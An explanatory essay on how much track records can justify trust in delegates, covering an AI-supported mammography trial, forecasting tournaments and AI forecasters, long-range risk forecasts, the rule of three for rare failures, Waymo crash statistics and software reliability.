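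*Sensitivity* here is the share of all the cancers in the table that screening caught. The increase is statistically significant, but it needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, yet there were only 11 fewer interval cancers. Some of the additional cancers might have become dangerous later, and finding those early would be valuable. Others might never have harmed anyone, and treating them would do only harm. Finding either kind raises sensitivity. Results from later screening rounds should help show how many there were of each.

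The clearest gain was in radiologists' time. In *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, Lång, Josefsson and colleagues analyzed results for the first 80,033 women and found that AI support reduced readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345, when the two groups were nearly equal in size. They had planned this analysis in advance as a safety check and would have considered AI support unsafe if it had found three or fewer cancers per 1,000 women. It found 6.1, compared with 5.1 under standard reading.

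Radiologists kept control of every diagnosis, and the AI mainly determined which scans got a second reader. At least one radiologist read each scan and decided whether to call the woman back, and two could meet to discuss difficult cases. Only radiologists with more than two years' experience could read scans alone. Radiologists had instructions to call back women in the highest 1% of risk scores, except where the alarm was obviously false. Scans that the AI failed to process got the standard reading.

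The trial is therefore strong evidence for one version of one AI system working with experienced Swedish radiologists and one type of X-ray machine. It provides little evidence about what would happen if the AI read scans alone. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability*, a review of the wider debate, similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explanations.

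### Judging employees by results

An employer may not be able to follow a buyer's or an engineer's reasoning, but can easily see how a project turned out. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey showed in 1988 that a single result can distort how people judge the thinking behind a decision, an effect psychologists call *outcome bias*. They asked students to rate medical and financial decisions. In one case, a doctor performed a heart operation that would relieve a man's pain and probably lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. Students rated the doctor's thinking worse if they read that the man had died, even though they had the same information about the risks and generally thought that the outcome shouldn't count.

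It was a mistake because the students already knew the odds. A manager who doesn't know what the buyer knew has more reason to look at results, but one result is very weak evidence. Suppose one buyer's purchases turn out well 70% of the time and another's 50% of the time. If the manager compares one purchase by each, the better buyer will look worse 15% of the time, and the two will look equally good half the time. After 20 purchases each, the better buyer will look worse only about 7% of the time.

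Managers can instead hold people to account for how they decide. In a 1999 review of the research, Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock found that accountability encourages careful, self-critical thinking only under particular conditions. People need to know before they make up their minds that they will have to explain themselves, because people who have to justify a choice they have already made often just defend it. Their audience should be well informed, have a legitimate reason to ask, and care about accuracy and how they decided, not about a particular answer. It also helps if people don't know the audience's views, so that they can't just agree with them.

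Later experiments were more favourable to judging by results. In 2011 Bart de Langhe, Stijn van Osselaer and Berend Wierenga asked people to make predictions from several clues. Holding people accountable for their process improved predictions when the effects of the clues added up, but not when the effect of one clue depended on another. They argued that this accountability strengthens step-by-step analysis but does not help judgements based on resemblance to remembered cases. Experts also find such judgements the hardest to put into words.

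Welton Chang and colleagues, including Tetlock, reported a much longer test in 2017. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 forecasters to different kinds of accountability, or none, for ten months. Those accountable for accuracy made better forecasts than those accountable for process, and their lead grew over time. But those accountable for process shared knowledge that was more useful to others. Forecasters accountable for both were more accurate than those accountable only for process, and shared more useful knowledge than those accountable only for accuracy. An employer who cares only about this year's forecasts may therefore be right to focus on the score, but one who also needs to train successors has good reason to keep asking how people reached their answers.

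### What the public wants

People subject to AI decisions seem to want both accuracy and explanations. Nussberger and colleagues ran seven studies with 2,475 people in the United States and Britain. In the first, participants rated how important it was to be able to explain AI systems in 20 uses, even if the systems were accurate. They rated it most important for parole decisions and least important for organising photographs. Explanations generally mattered more when the stakes were high or when the AI was allocating something scarce, such as vaccines. Even for a system with 90% accuracy, people rated explanations as more than moderately important.

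In two further studies, participants moved a slider between an AI that was completely accurate but impossible to explain and one that was completely explainable but not at all accurate. On average they leaned towards accuracy, slightly more when the stakes were high. This is compatible with the earlier results, since people may care more about both accuracy and explainability when more is at stake.

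The preference was modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation from the neutral point. The researchers acknowledge that they may have inflated it by defining accuracy as making fewer mistakes. Few people face a choice between perfect accuracy and none. Someone who would reject an explainable but useless diagnosis might still accept a system that was 1% less accurate in return for an explanation.

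The slider also left out who would be responsible for the decision. Ploug (2021) included this in a Danish survey in which people chose between hospital AI systems that differed in several ways. Respondents cared most about a doctor keeping final responsibility, followed by explanations and then tests for discrimination.

### Liability, appeal and withdrawal

A track record can show how often a delegate has been wrong, but not who will pay for the next mistake. *Liability*, the legal duty to pay for harm, gives a drug company a reason to look for dangers that patients couldn't find. Its effect depends on who bears the loss. Kagan trusted the police to train their dogs well partly because inaccurate dogs waste officers' time and expose them to unnecessary risks. But a fruitless search also harms an innocent driver, and the police have less reason to consider that harm.

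Liability can also punish a delegate with a good record. The maker of Bendectin stopped selling it in 1983 because of the burden of lawsuits. According to Blackmun's opinion, the company's expert had reviewed more than 30 studies covering over 130,000 patients, and none had found that the drug caused birth defects. In 2013 US regulators approved a new pill with the same two active ingredients. Many American women went without a useful medicine for those 30 years, partly because courts struggled to tell good evidence of harm from bad.

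An appeal deals with the individual case, which even a system with an excellent record can get wrong. Kagan let defendants challenge a particular alert as well as the dog's training, for example by showing that the officer had cued the dog or that the team was working in unfamiliar conditions. The draft Rule 707 would require advance notice of AI evidence to give the other side time to prepare a challenge. Appeals can also expose false claims that a decision is impossible to explain. Nussberger and colleagues describe officials who blamed a "very complex algorithm" after administrators received Covid-19 vaccines ahead of frontline health workers. The algorithm was a fairly simple formula that people had written by hand.

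Finally, institutions can stop relying on a delegate, and it helps to decide in advance what would make them stop. The MASAI researchers set a minimum detection rate. Aldo's one-year certificate had expired the year before he first sniffed Harris's truck, but Florida didn't require certification, so he kept working. Kagan accepted his continued training instead.

Withdrawing an AI system also requires an alternative. Lång wants continuous monitoring wherever clinics introduce AI, because its effects may differ between places and change over time. But if the Swedish clinics found that the system had got worse and went back to double reading, they would need about 80% more readings for the same number of women. The longer they had relied on AI to make up for a shortage of radiologists, the harder it would be to find people to do the extra readings.

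## Do forecasting records carry over to politics and to the distant future?

Journalists and officials ask political experts whether a government will fall or a war will spread, but they have usually moved on to other questions by the time the outcome is known, and hardly anyone keeps track of who was right. The psychologist Philip Tetlock, who worked on the accountability experiments described earlier, began recording experts' forecasts in the 1980s. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), he collected about 28,000 predictions from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. He typically asked how likely it was that something would stay the same, increase or decrease, and scored the answers much as meteorologists score forecasts of rain.

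About 15% of the events that the experts called impossible happened, and about 25% of those they called certain didn't. Simple formulas that extended recent trends predicted better than the experts did. Experts who drew on many ideas and often changed their minds did better than those who explained everything with one big theory. The popular summary, which the Long Now Foundation repeats, is that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp", but this describes only the average expert.

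### The Good Judgment Project

In 2011 IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence services, started a four-year forecasting tournament with about 500 questions, such as whether Greece would leave the euro. Most had an answer within a year. Tetlock and Barbara Mellers entered a team called the Good Judgment Project, which collected more than a million forecasts from thousands of volunteers. Forecasters could revise their probabilities every day, and the project averaged their Brier scores over the days a question was open, so those who were right early scored better.

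The project won, and its best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of daily forecasts on 200 questions, according to *Research summary prediction polling*. Like Finley's 96.6%, this figure is hard to interpret without knowing how often a forecast of "nothing will change" would have been right.

After the first year, the project picked the best 2% of its forecasters, 58 of about 2,800, and called them *superforecasters*. Their average Brier score was about 0.125, compared with 0.185 for everyone else (lower is better). Some of that lead must have been luck, because the project had chosen them for their good scores. But about 70% of superforecasters kept their place from one year to the next. If their lead had been all luck, only about one of the 58 would have finished in the top 2% again.

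That is strong evidence of lasting skill, but some of the skill may come from working in teams. The project put superforecasters in teams together, and its experiments found that teams forecast better than people working alone. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* lists teamwork and training in probability among the factors associated with accuracy, alongside intelligence, political knowledge and open-mindedness. Someone who hires a single superforecaster may therefore get less accurate forecasts than the record would lead them to expect.

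Many people object that each political event is unique, so nobody can put a probability on it. Tetlock replied, in an interview with the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, that we can group hundreds of these "allegedly unique events" and check whether forecasters are calibrated across them. He said the best ones are. This reply works because calibration doesn't require the events to resemble one another, but a forecaster can still be well calibrated overall and badly wrong about wars. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about a million settled questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecasts generally matched what happened but were systematically biased in some highly consequential areas.

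### AI forecasters in 2026

AI systems have roughly caught up with the best human forecasters on short-range questions. The Forecasting Research Institute, which Tetlock helped to found, tests them on ForecastBench, which takes half its questions from prediction markets and forecasting websites and half from data series such as share prices. In October 2025, the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* reported Brier scores of 0.101 for the best model and 0.081 for superforecasters (lower is better). By July 2026, its *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* found no statistically significant difference between superforecasters and the top systems from Cassi AI, xAI and Google DeepMind.

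Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes this comparison in *Not So Fast*. The human scores date from July 2024, when superforecasters answered only once and worked largely alone. They normally discuss questions and update their answers. The institute acknowledges that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and planned a new round of human forecasts for autumn 2026.

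The forecasting website Metaculus has more recent human scores. Ten professional forecasters ("Pros") answer the same new questions as the AI systems ("bots"), and Metaculus hides the Pros' answers so the bots can't copy them. It then compares the Pros' combined forecast with that of the ten best bots, using a logarithmic score. A score of −20 means the bots typically gave the actual outcome a probability about 18% lower than the Pros did. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) gives the whole series of scores.

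| Season | Bots' score against Pros | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Q4 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Q2 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

The best individual forecasters are still human. Four of the ten Pros beat every bot in the summer, down from nine in the spring. The Pros no longer have the large lead that Good Judgment had cited in support of its case.

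In November the company published a new comparison, *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026). Its forecasts for 16 Senate races, from the day before the US elections, had a Brier score of 0.086, compared with 0.101 for the prediction market Polymarket. But the 16 results were not independent. Superforecasters gave Democrats a better chance than the market did in Iowa, Kansas, Ohio and Michigan, and Democrats won all four in a year when they did well nationally. Someone who had only guessed that the party would do well could have gained the same advantage.

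Robert de Neufville, a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, wrote in 2025 that language models couldn't compete with the best human forecasters. He changed his mind in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), partly because an AI system can do a week of his research in half an hour. Preseen's system, for example, read Ethiopian election results in Amharic. He still thinks a probability alone is of limited use to people making decisions, who also need to know why an event is likely and what would change its chances.

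### How tests of AI forecasters go wrong

The quickest way to test an AI forecaster is to ask it about past events that happened after its training data ended. Paleka, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters*, warn that the answers can leak into such tests in many ways. The training data may run later than the developer thinks, and a web search limited to old pages may return one that somebody has since updated. Telling the model to ignore later events doesn't solve the problem. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) cites an experiment in which models given that instruction did not forecast like models that had never been trained on those events.

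The choice of questions can also reveal the answers. Suppose that in 2024 people asked 100 questions of the form "Will this happen before 2030?", and that 20 of the events will happen. By the end of 2026, perhaps eight have happened, and those questions have settled as "yes". The others remain open because nobody can settle a "no" until 2030. A test built from the settled questions would favour a model that always says "yes", just as checking rain forecasts only on wet days favours a forecaster who always predicts rain. Testers can avoid this bias by waiting for the deadline or by asking only questions with short deadlines.

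Tests on future events stop answers from leaking, but AI systems can still copy other people's forecasts. ForecastBench shows entrants a recent market price for each market question. In *The Copier Line*, Dominus (2026) calculated that submitting that price unchanged would score 70.9 on the benchmark's index, where higher is better. Of the 273 entries on the leaderboard, 204 scored no higher. The institute's baseline models scored 68.1 with the price and 51.5 without it. Always answering 50% would have scored 50. Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters showed much sign of beating the market, and the superforecasters' result is based on 57 questions.

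Stories of huge profits are weaker evidence of skill than they seem. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander (2026) describes meeting a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the prediction market Kalshi in seven months. Alexander believes him, and the result would be extraordinary for a trader picked in advance. But if 100,000 people with no skill each placed fair bets with $35 until they had lost it all or reached $2 million, one or two would succeed.

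Even a flawless test of this kind covers only events weeks or months away. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), it remains an open question whether AI systems would be as well calibrated on vaguer questions about the more distant future.

### A forecast for 2060

A coastal city deciding this year how high to build a sea wall might hear from one adviser that the sea has a 5% chance of overtopping the cheaper design by 2060, and from another that the chance is 40%. The city won't find out who was closer until 34 years after it has to decide. It can't easily check the advisers' past performance at this range either, because any 34-year forecast that has already come due was made in 1992 or earlier. The people who made those forecasts have probably retired, and their methods may no longer be in use.

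Old forecasts also make poor records. Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be* examined predictions such as one from 1980 that the world's population would reach 6.35 billion in 2000. The true figure was about 6.1 billion, so the forecast was 4% too high. We can't tell whether that was a success, because the forecasters didn't say how sure they were. The study's main conclusion, quoted in *How feasible is long range forecasting*, is that such exercises teach us little. Many of the forecasts were too vague to judge, the facts needed to check others were hard to find, and few included a degree of confidence.

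In 1988 and 1997, Tetlock asked specialists and generalists how likely certain changes were within 5, 10 and 25 years, and those forecasts have since been scored. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2024) report in *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* that specialists did better at predicting which countries would acquire nuclear weapons, but not which borders would change. Accuracy also declined faster on topics where specialists had shown no advantage at shorter range. A short-range record may therefore help identify subjects on which long-range forecasts are worth having.

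These conditions were favourable, since Tetlock and colleagues deliberately chose things that change slowly. The results also depend on a few events. The specialists' lead grew when the researchers recalculated the scores as if Iran had built a nuclear bomb before 2022, but disappeared when they assumed a nuclear war instead.

### Short-run accuracy and views on extinction

No one can score estimates of the risk of human extinction, so the Forecasting Research Institute looked for an indirect way to tell whose to believe. In 2022 it asked 169 superforecasters and subject experts 172 questions, ranging from AI test scores in 2024 to the chance of extinction by 2100. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* scores the forecasts on the first 38 questions whose answers became known.

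Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, but both made large mistakes. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave it 8.6%, but AI systems reached that standard in July 2025. Both groups also greatly overestimated progress in removing carbon dioxide from the air. Like the experts in Tetlock's first study, the average participant failed to beat two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the trend will continue".

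The institute then compared each person's accuracy with their estimates of long-run risks. All the correlations were close to zero, meaning that accurate forecasters were no more or less worried than inaccurate ones. Nobody knows which long-run estimates are right, so the comparison can't show whether short-run skill helps at long range. It may also have hidden a modest relationship, because the participants differed little in skill and 38 questions may be too few to separate them reliably. For now, people can't settle the argument about extinction by siding with whoever scored best.

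AI's progress surprised the experts less than the superforecasters. On four AI tests, including the Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average chance of 24.6%, compared with the superforecasters' 9.7%. This is limited reason to side with the experts about AI, because the four results probably share a cause and so are more like one success than four. A group can also be right that AI will improve quickly without being right about what it will do to us.

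### Scoring early indicators

One substitute for waiting is to score forecasters on events that should happen earlier if the distant outcome is on its way. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, propose arranging such events in a tree. The chance of a catastrophe C splits according to whether an early event E happens:

P(C) = P(E) × P(C | E) + P(not E) × P(C | not E)

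They use an *evidence ratio* to measure how informative forecasters think an early event is. This is the gap between the average forecast if the event happens and the average if it doesn't, divided by the typical spread among forecasters. In their made-up example, forecasters give a 45% chance that world economic growth will exceed 15% a year by 2045 if AI is good at software engineering by 2030, and a 10% chance if it isn't. If individual answers in each case varied by about 10 percentage points, the ratio would be 35/10 = 3.5. Whether the Red Sox win the 2030 World Series makes no difference to the growth forecast, so its ratio is zero.

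Scoring E, however, tests only P(E). Suppose two forecasters both say that E is 90% likely, and it happens. They get the same score even if one thinks a catastrophe will now follow with a probability of 20% and the other says 0.1%, because their estimates of the link between E and the catastrophe remain unscored. The evidence ratio doesn't help, because it measures what forecasters believe about the link and would be high for a mistake they all shared. Karger and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how fast such links weaken with time.

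In practice, early indicators may do very little to settle disagreements about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed about AI. The worried group put the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They searched for questions that would be resolved by 2030 and whose answers would change their minds the most. They expected the answer to one of the best questions to narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points by only about one point.

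### Scoring forecasters on one another's answers

*Reciprocal scoring* grades forecasts without using the outcome, so scores are available within days, even for a question about 2100. Organisers divide forecasters with good records into two groups that can't communicate, and reward each person for predicting the other group's median answer. If everyone expects the others to work hard and aim for the truth, the best way to predict their answer is to do the same.

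Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021) tested this in *Reciprocal Scoring*, using questions whose answers they could later check. They randomly assigned some people to reciprocal scoring and others to ordinary scoring against the outcome. The two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than people who were not scored.

Karger and colleagues also explain how the method can fail. Suppose Anna, Bob and Charlie must estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century, and win a prize if their answers match. Careful work would lead them to 500 million, and a quick web search to 100 million. They win if they all say 500 million, but also if they all say 100 million or all say zero. If Bob and Charlie know that Anna always does the work, they can expect to match her answer only by doing it too. The organisers must therefore find someone like Anna and convince the others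 that they have found her.

Private knowledge causes a different problem, because a forecaster who has read an important article in an obscure language gains nothing by using it if the other group hasn't seen it. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. Large teams won't help with knowledge that someone must keep secret, such as the abilities of an unreleased AI model.

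Making a team larger does not protect it against an error that nearly everyone shares. Suppose that in 2022 a superforecaster believed that AI had a 30% chance of winning Olympiad gold by 2025, and knew that her peers would say about 2%. Under reciprocal scoring, she would have done best to say 2% as well. Under the Brier score, where lower is better, she would have scored 0.49 for saying 30% instead of 0.96 for saying 2% when the event happened. The choice of peers matters just as much. Reciprocal scoring would pull a forecaster's estimate of the risk of extinction from AI towards 0.12% if she had to predict the sceptics, and towards 20% if she had to predict the worried group.

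The evidence that the method works comes from questions that were settled soon enough for skilled people to learn from their mistakes, which nobody has yet been able to do with questions about 2100.

### Markets that settle on later judgements

A prediction market on a distant event also has trouble attracting traders. At 4% interest, a contract that pays £1 in 34 years is worth only 26p now, even to a trader who is certain of collecting. The market could pay interest on the stakes, but few traders want to wait until 2060 to learn whether they were right.

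Organisers can pay forecasters sooner by settling a question according to what somebody thinks in, say, 2030. The institute's 2022 tournament had no market, but it included a question of this kind, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The question doesn't require an agreed definition, but its answer depends on Bostrom, who could use an unusual definition or decline to comment.

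A market could instead pay out according to the price of the same contract in 2030. Traders would then have to predict what other traders will think. Someone who thinks a catastrophe is 20% likely, but expects the 2030 price to imply 5%, would expect to lose money by buying at 10%. Even if she is right about the risk, she has a reason to buy only if she expects other traders to move towards her view by 2030. Paying out on later opinions is most useful when strong evidence will arrive before the payment date, because those opinions will then be better informed. If the evidence won't arrive until 2050, traders in 2030 will know little more than traders today.

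### What counts as a record?

Nobody can produce a scored record on the distant future, so people often point to other successes. *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records*, an essay posted online in 2022, objects to this. It counts forecasts as a track record only if they were recorded in advance, were clear enough for people to agree on whether they came true, included numbers, and were too numerous to be a fluke. It compares people who don't meet this standard to a pundit who constantly warns of market trouble and takes credit for every fall.

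Its main target is Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for more than two decades that advanced AI could wipe out humanity. He had mocked the forecasters on Metaculus for being slow to change their minds, and claimed that events had supported his views more than those of the economist Robin Hanson, whom he debated in 2008 on the future of AI. The essay replies that Yudkowsky had published no comparable forecasts, and that people still disagree about who came out ahead in the debate.

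Others think this use of "track record" is too narrow. Linus Pauling won a Nobel Prize for his work on chemical bonds and later promoted huge doses of vitamin C on poor evidence. He attached no probabilities to either, yet anyone deciding how far to trust him would want to know about both. Defenders of the broader use also argue that critics who refuse to count a thinker's vague successes should ignore his vague failures too.

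Both sides have a point, because the two kinds of record show different things. Pauling's discoveries, which other chemists checked thoroughly, show that he was an outstanding chemist. But they don't show how often he was right when he felt 90% sure. Measuring that requires stated probabilities, and Yudkowsky has said he fears his would be worse than his intuitions.

A broad thesis that proves right counts in a forecaster's favor to the extent that rival views made it unlikely. The pundit's warnings count for little, because markets fall from time to time whether or not he understands them. Yudkowsky's early insistence that AI would become enormously important counts for more, because many people at the time disagreed, although he wasn't alone in saying it. It's hard to say how much more without a full list of his other predictions.

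Yudkowsky did put a number on one of his disagreements. In a bet that the essay acknowledges, he gave AI at least a 16% chance of gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by the end of 2025, and the AI researcher Paul Christiano gave it 8%. Yudkowsky won. Because he had thought the result about twice as likely, it favours his judgement by a factor of about two. That is modest evidence for his judgement about a forecast for 2025, and much weaker evidence for his judgement about whether AI will destroy us.

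## How long must a record be when failures are rare?

Forecasts about 2100 have no record because their outcomes come too late. A delegate that rarely fails poses a similar problem even when people learn every outcome immediately, because a short record may contain no failures.

Suppose an AI system has approved 1,000 payments for a bank and none went to a fraudster. The bank can't conclude that none ever will. If the system fails with probability p on each payment, and the payments are independent, its chance of n successes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, we can set this chance to 5% and solve for p:

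(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n

Under the *rule of three*, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n after n independent trials without a failure. For the bank's 1,000 payments, that is 0.3%. A system with that failure rate would still have had a 5% chance of a clean record, and one with a failure rate of one in 1,000 would have had a 37% chance. To show that the failure rate is below one in a million, the bank would need about three million payments without a failure.

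The three in the formula depends on how confident the bank wants to be. It becomes 4.6 for 99% confidence and 0.7 for 50%. A single failure raises the 95% limit from 3/n to about 4.7/n, so the bank would need about 4.7 million payments instead of three million.

### Driverless cars

In 2013, 1.09 people died on American roads for every 100 million miles that vehicles travelled. In *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock calculated that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate was no higher. The rule of three gives this figure, since 3 divided by 1.09 per 100 million is about 275 million. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. From 2009 to 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles.

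The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum, because the cars would have to drive further if there were a death. Cars five times as safe as human drivers would have about a 45% chance of at least one death over that distance. Cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of showing that they were safer. Measuring more common events takes much less driving. By the same calculation, 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show that driverless cars match the human rate of reported injuries.

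In *Challenges and Approaches to Realizing Autonomous Vehicle Safety and Mobility Benefits*, Kalra (2017) told Congress that nobody had a proven, practical way to establish the safety of autonomous vehicles before widespread use. She suggested letting manufacturers sell a small number first, and more once those had proved safe.

By the end of June 2026, Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in five American metropolitan areas. It compares the number of crashes its cars had, whoever was at fault, with the number it would expect from human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are approximate because they come from Waymo's rounded figures.

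| Worst outcome of the crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | −82% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | −82% |
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | −95% |

The differences are far too large to be due to chance. Even for serious crashes, of which Waymo had only three, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval is about nine, compared with the 58 expected.

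At the national rate, human drivers would have caused about three deaths over this distance, so even a record with no deaths would have fallen just short of 95% confidence that Waymo's cars cause fewer. A record with one death would have been far from settling the question. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to compare deaths, and it reports them only together with serious injuries. In September 2026 Waymo called its data "unequivocal", which is fair for injuries but not for deaths.

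Clean records can differ widely in how much evidence they provide. Waymo had no serious crashes in Los Angeles, Austin or Atlanta, so its table gives a 100% reduction for each city. Human drivers would have had about ten such crashes in Los Angeles, with a chance of less than one in 10,000 of having none. In Austin they would have had between three and four, with a 3% chance of none. In Atlanta they would have had about two, with a 15% chance of none, so the clean record there is weak evidence of a reduction.

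Researchers outside the company have reached a similar overall conclusion. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund. The study covered about 50 million driverless miles from 2021 to 2024. In those years companies had to report even minor scrapes that most people would never mention to the police, so the researchers excluded these. Waymo's cars had 68% fewer of the remaining crashes per mile than human drivers, and 81% fewer injury crashes. In Austin they had 4% more crashes, but the sample was small. The researchers couldn't calculate rates for other companies, which don't publish their mileage.

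### Software that must almost never fail

Engineers faced this problem long before driverless cars. Aviation authorities commonly require that a passenger jet's critical systems suffer fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites an estimate that even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10% chance of such a failure over 30 years. An aircraft also has many critical systems, each of which could fail.

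When failures are very rare, no one can test software long enough to measure how often it fails. In a 1993 NASA paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Testers would wait an average of ten billion hours, or more than a million years, to see one failure. If they ran 10,000 copies at once, the average wait would still be 114 years.

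Littlewood and Strigini asked what a clean run tells someone who knows nothing else about a program and starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely. If the program has run for t hours without failing, the chance that it will run for another s hours is

t/(t + s)

When s equals t, the chance is one half. A program that has run for 1,000 hours without failing therefore has an even chance of lasting another 1,000. Its chance of lasting another 100 is 91%, and its chance of lasting another 10,000 is 9%. On the same assumptions, there is a 95% probability that the failure rate is below 3/t, which agrees with the rule of three. People would have to watch a program run for a billion hours without failure before it had an even chance of lasting another billion.

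Finding and fixing faults during testing brings diminishing returns, because the faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up first. Later faults take longer to find, and fixing them improves the program less. In one military system that Littlewood and Strigini describe, the total testing time was almost 12 times as long by the 130th failure as by the 40th, but the estimated average time to the next failure had risen by a factor of less than four. In some other large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in about 5,000 years of running.

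A repair can also introduce a new fault. To be highly confident that it hasn't, testers have to run the repaired program for a long time without failure, almost as if they were starting the record again. Developers who keep updating an AI model have the same difficulty.

### What evidence about the design can add

Some complex software turns out to be extremely reliable. The computerised switches in the Bell telephone network reportedly met a requirement of no more than three minutes' downtime a year, until a large outage in January 1990. Engineers learned how reliable such products were by using many copies for years. They would have needed evidence other than a track record to know this beforehand.

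Such evidence can make a short record much more informative. Suppose engineers who have studied the bank's system are sure that it either is sound and fails once in ten million payments, or has a serious flaw and fails once in 1,000. They think a flaw is 10% likely. A flawed system would have less than a 1% chance of getting through 5,000 payments without a failure, so after a clean run of 5,000 the probability of a flaw falls to about 0.07%. The average failure rate they should expect is then below one in a million. The rule of three alone would have required three million payments without a failure to support that rate.

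Almost all of that confidence comes from the engineers' belief that no other failure rate is possible. A system that fails once in 100,000 payments would have had a 95% chance of passing the same test. If the engineers were wrong to rule out such a system, the 5,000 payments would hardly have helped them discover their mistake.

Littlewood and Strigini reach the same conclusion for someone who wants an even chance that a program will run for a million hours but can test it for only 1,000. That person essentially has to believe before the test begins that the program will run that long. A company's past successes don't justify such a strong belief. If all ten of its earlier systems met the standard, and we know nothing else, the chance that the next one will meet it is (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92%. Even that figure holds only if the new system is much like the old ones, and nobody has a good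 measure of how similar two programs are.

Other evidence about the design can also help. Engineers can keep a program simple, or make only small changes to one that is already trusted. They can also prove mathematically that a program has certain properties, but the proof applies to a formal description of the program and its surroundings, which may be wrong. Bridge builders allow for such errors by making a bridge stronger than their calculations require. Software engineers have no obvious equivalent, because software usually fails on a particular combination of inputs, not under too heavy a load.

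Waymo uses evidence of this kind to fill the gap in its record on deaths. Its researchers reconstructed fatal crashes in Chandler, Arizona, and simulated them with its system in place of a human driver. The system avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Waymo also points out that its system avoids speeding, drunk driving and distraction, which are among the leading causes of fatal crashes. These are good reasons to expect fewer deaths, and people can assess them before Waymo's cars have driven billions of miles. But a simulation of crashes that humans caused can't show whether the system will cause deaths in ways that humans don't.

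When failures are extremely rare, a track record can therefore replace only some of the reasons. It can show that a delegate isn't grossly unreliable, but further confidence in the delegate's safety has to come mostly from what people know about how it works.

### Copies, shared weaknesses and new conditions

The rule of three depends on the number of independent trials, which may be far smaller than the number of decisions an AI system has made. Suppose the bank's system goes on to approve a million payments without a mistake, but the invoices came from only 1,000 companies. Each company always uses its own layout, and the system reads any given layout either always correctly or always wrongly. The system has then passed only 1,000 independent tests. The upper limit on the share of layouts it would misread is 0.3%, 1,000 times the limit the bank would get by counting payments.

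If all copies of the model misread the same layouts, running more of them doesn't help, and their failures happen together. A human clerk who misunderstands a new kind of invoice makes a few bad payments before a colleague notices, but 1,000 copies of one model could all make the same mistake in one morning.

The bank might buy a second system from another company and pay only when both approve an invoice. If each wrongly approves 1% of invoices and their mistakes are independent, both will wrongly approve 0.01%. But some invoices are harder than others. If each system wrongly approves half of the hardest 2% and no others, and their mistakes within that group are independent, both will wrongly approve 0.5% of all invoices, which is 50 times as many.

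John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 separately written versions of a program would fail independently. They ran the versions on a million inputs and found that several failed on the same input much more often than independence would predict. Littlewood and Strigini explain that if one version fails on an input, the input is probably difficult, so another version is more likely to fail on it too. A second version still helps, but less than multiplying the two failure rates would suggest.

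Testing can easily miss joint failures. Butler and Finelli imagine three versions that each fail once in 10,000 hours, and a fault that makes two of them fail together once in 100,000 hours. Testers who ran them for a year would probably never see two fail at once. If they then assumed that the versions failed independently, they would estimate about three joint failures per 100 million hours, but the true rate would be more than 300 times higher.

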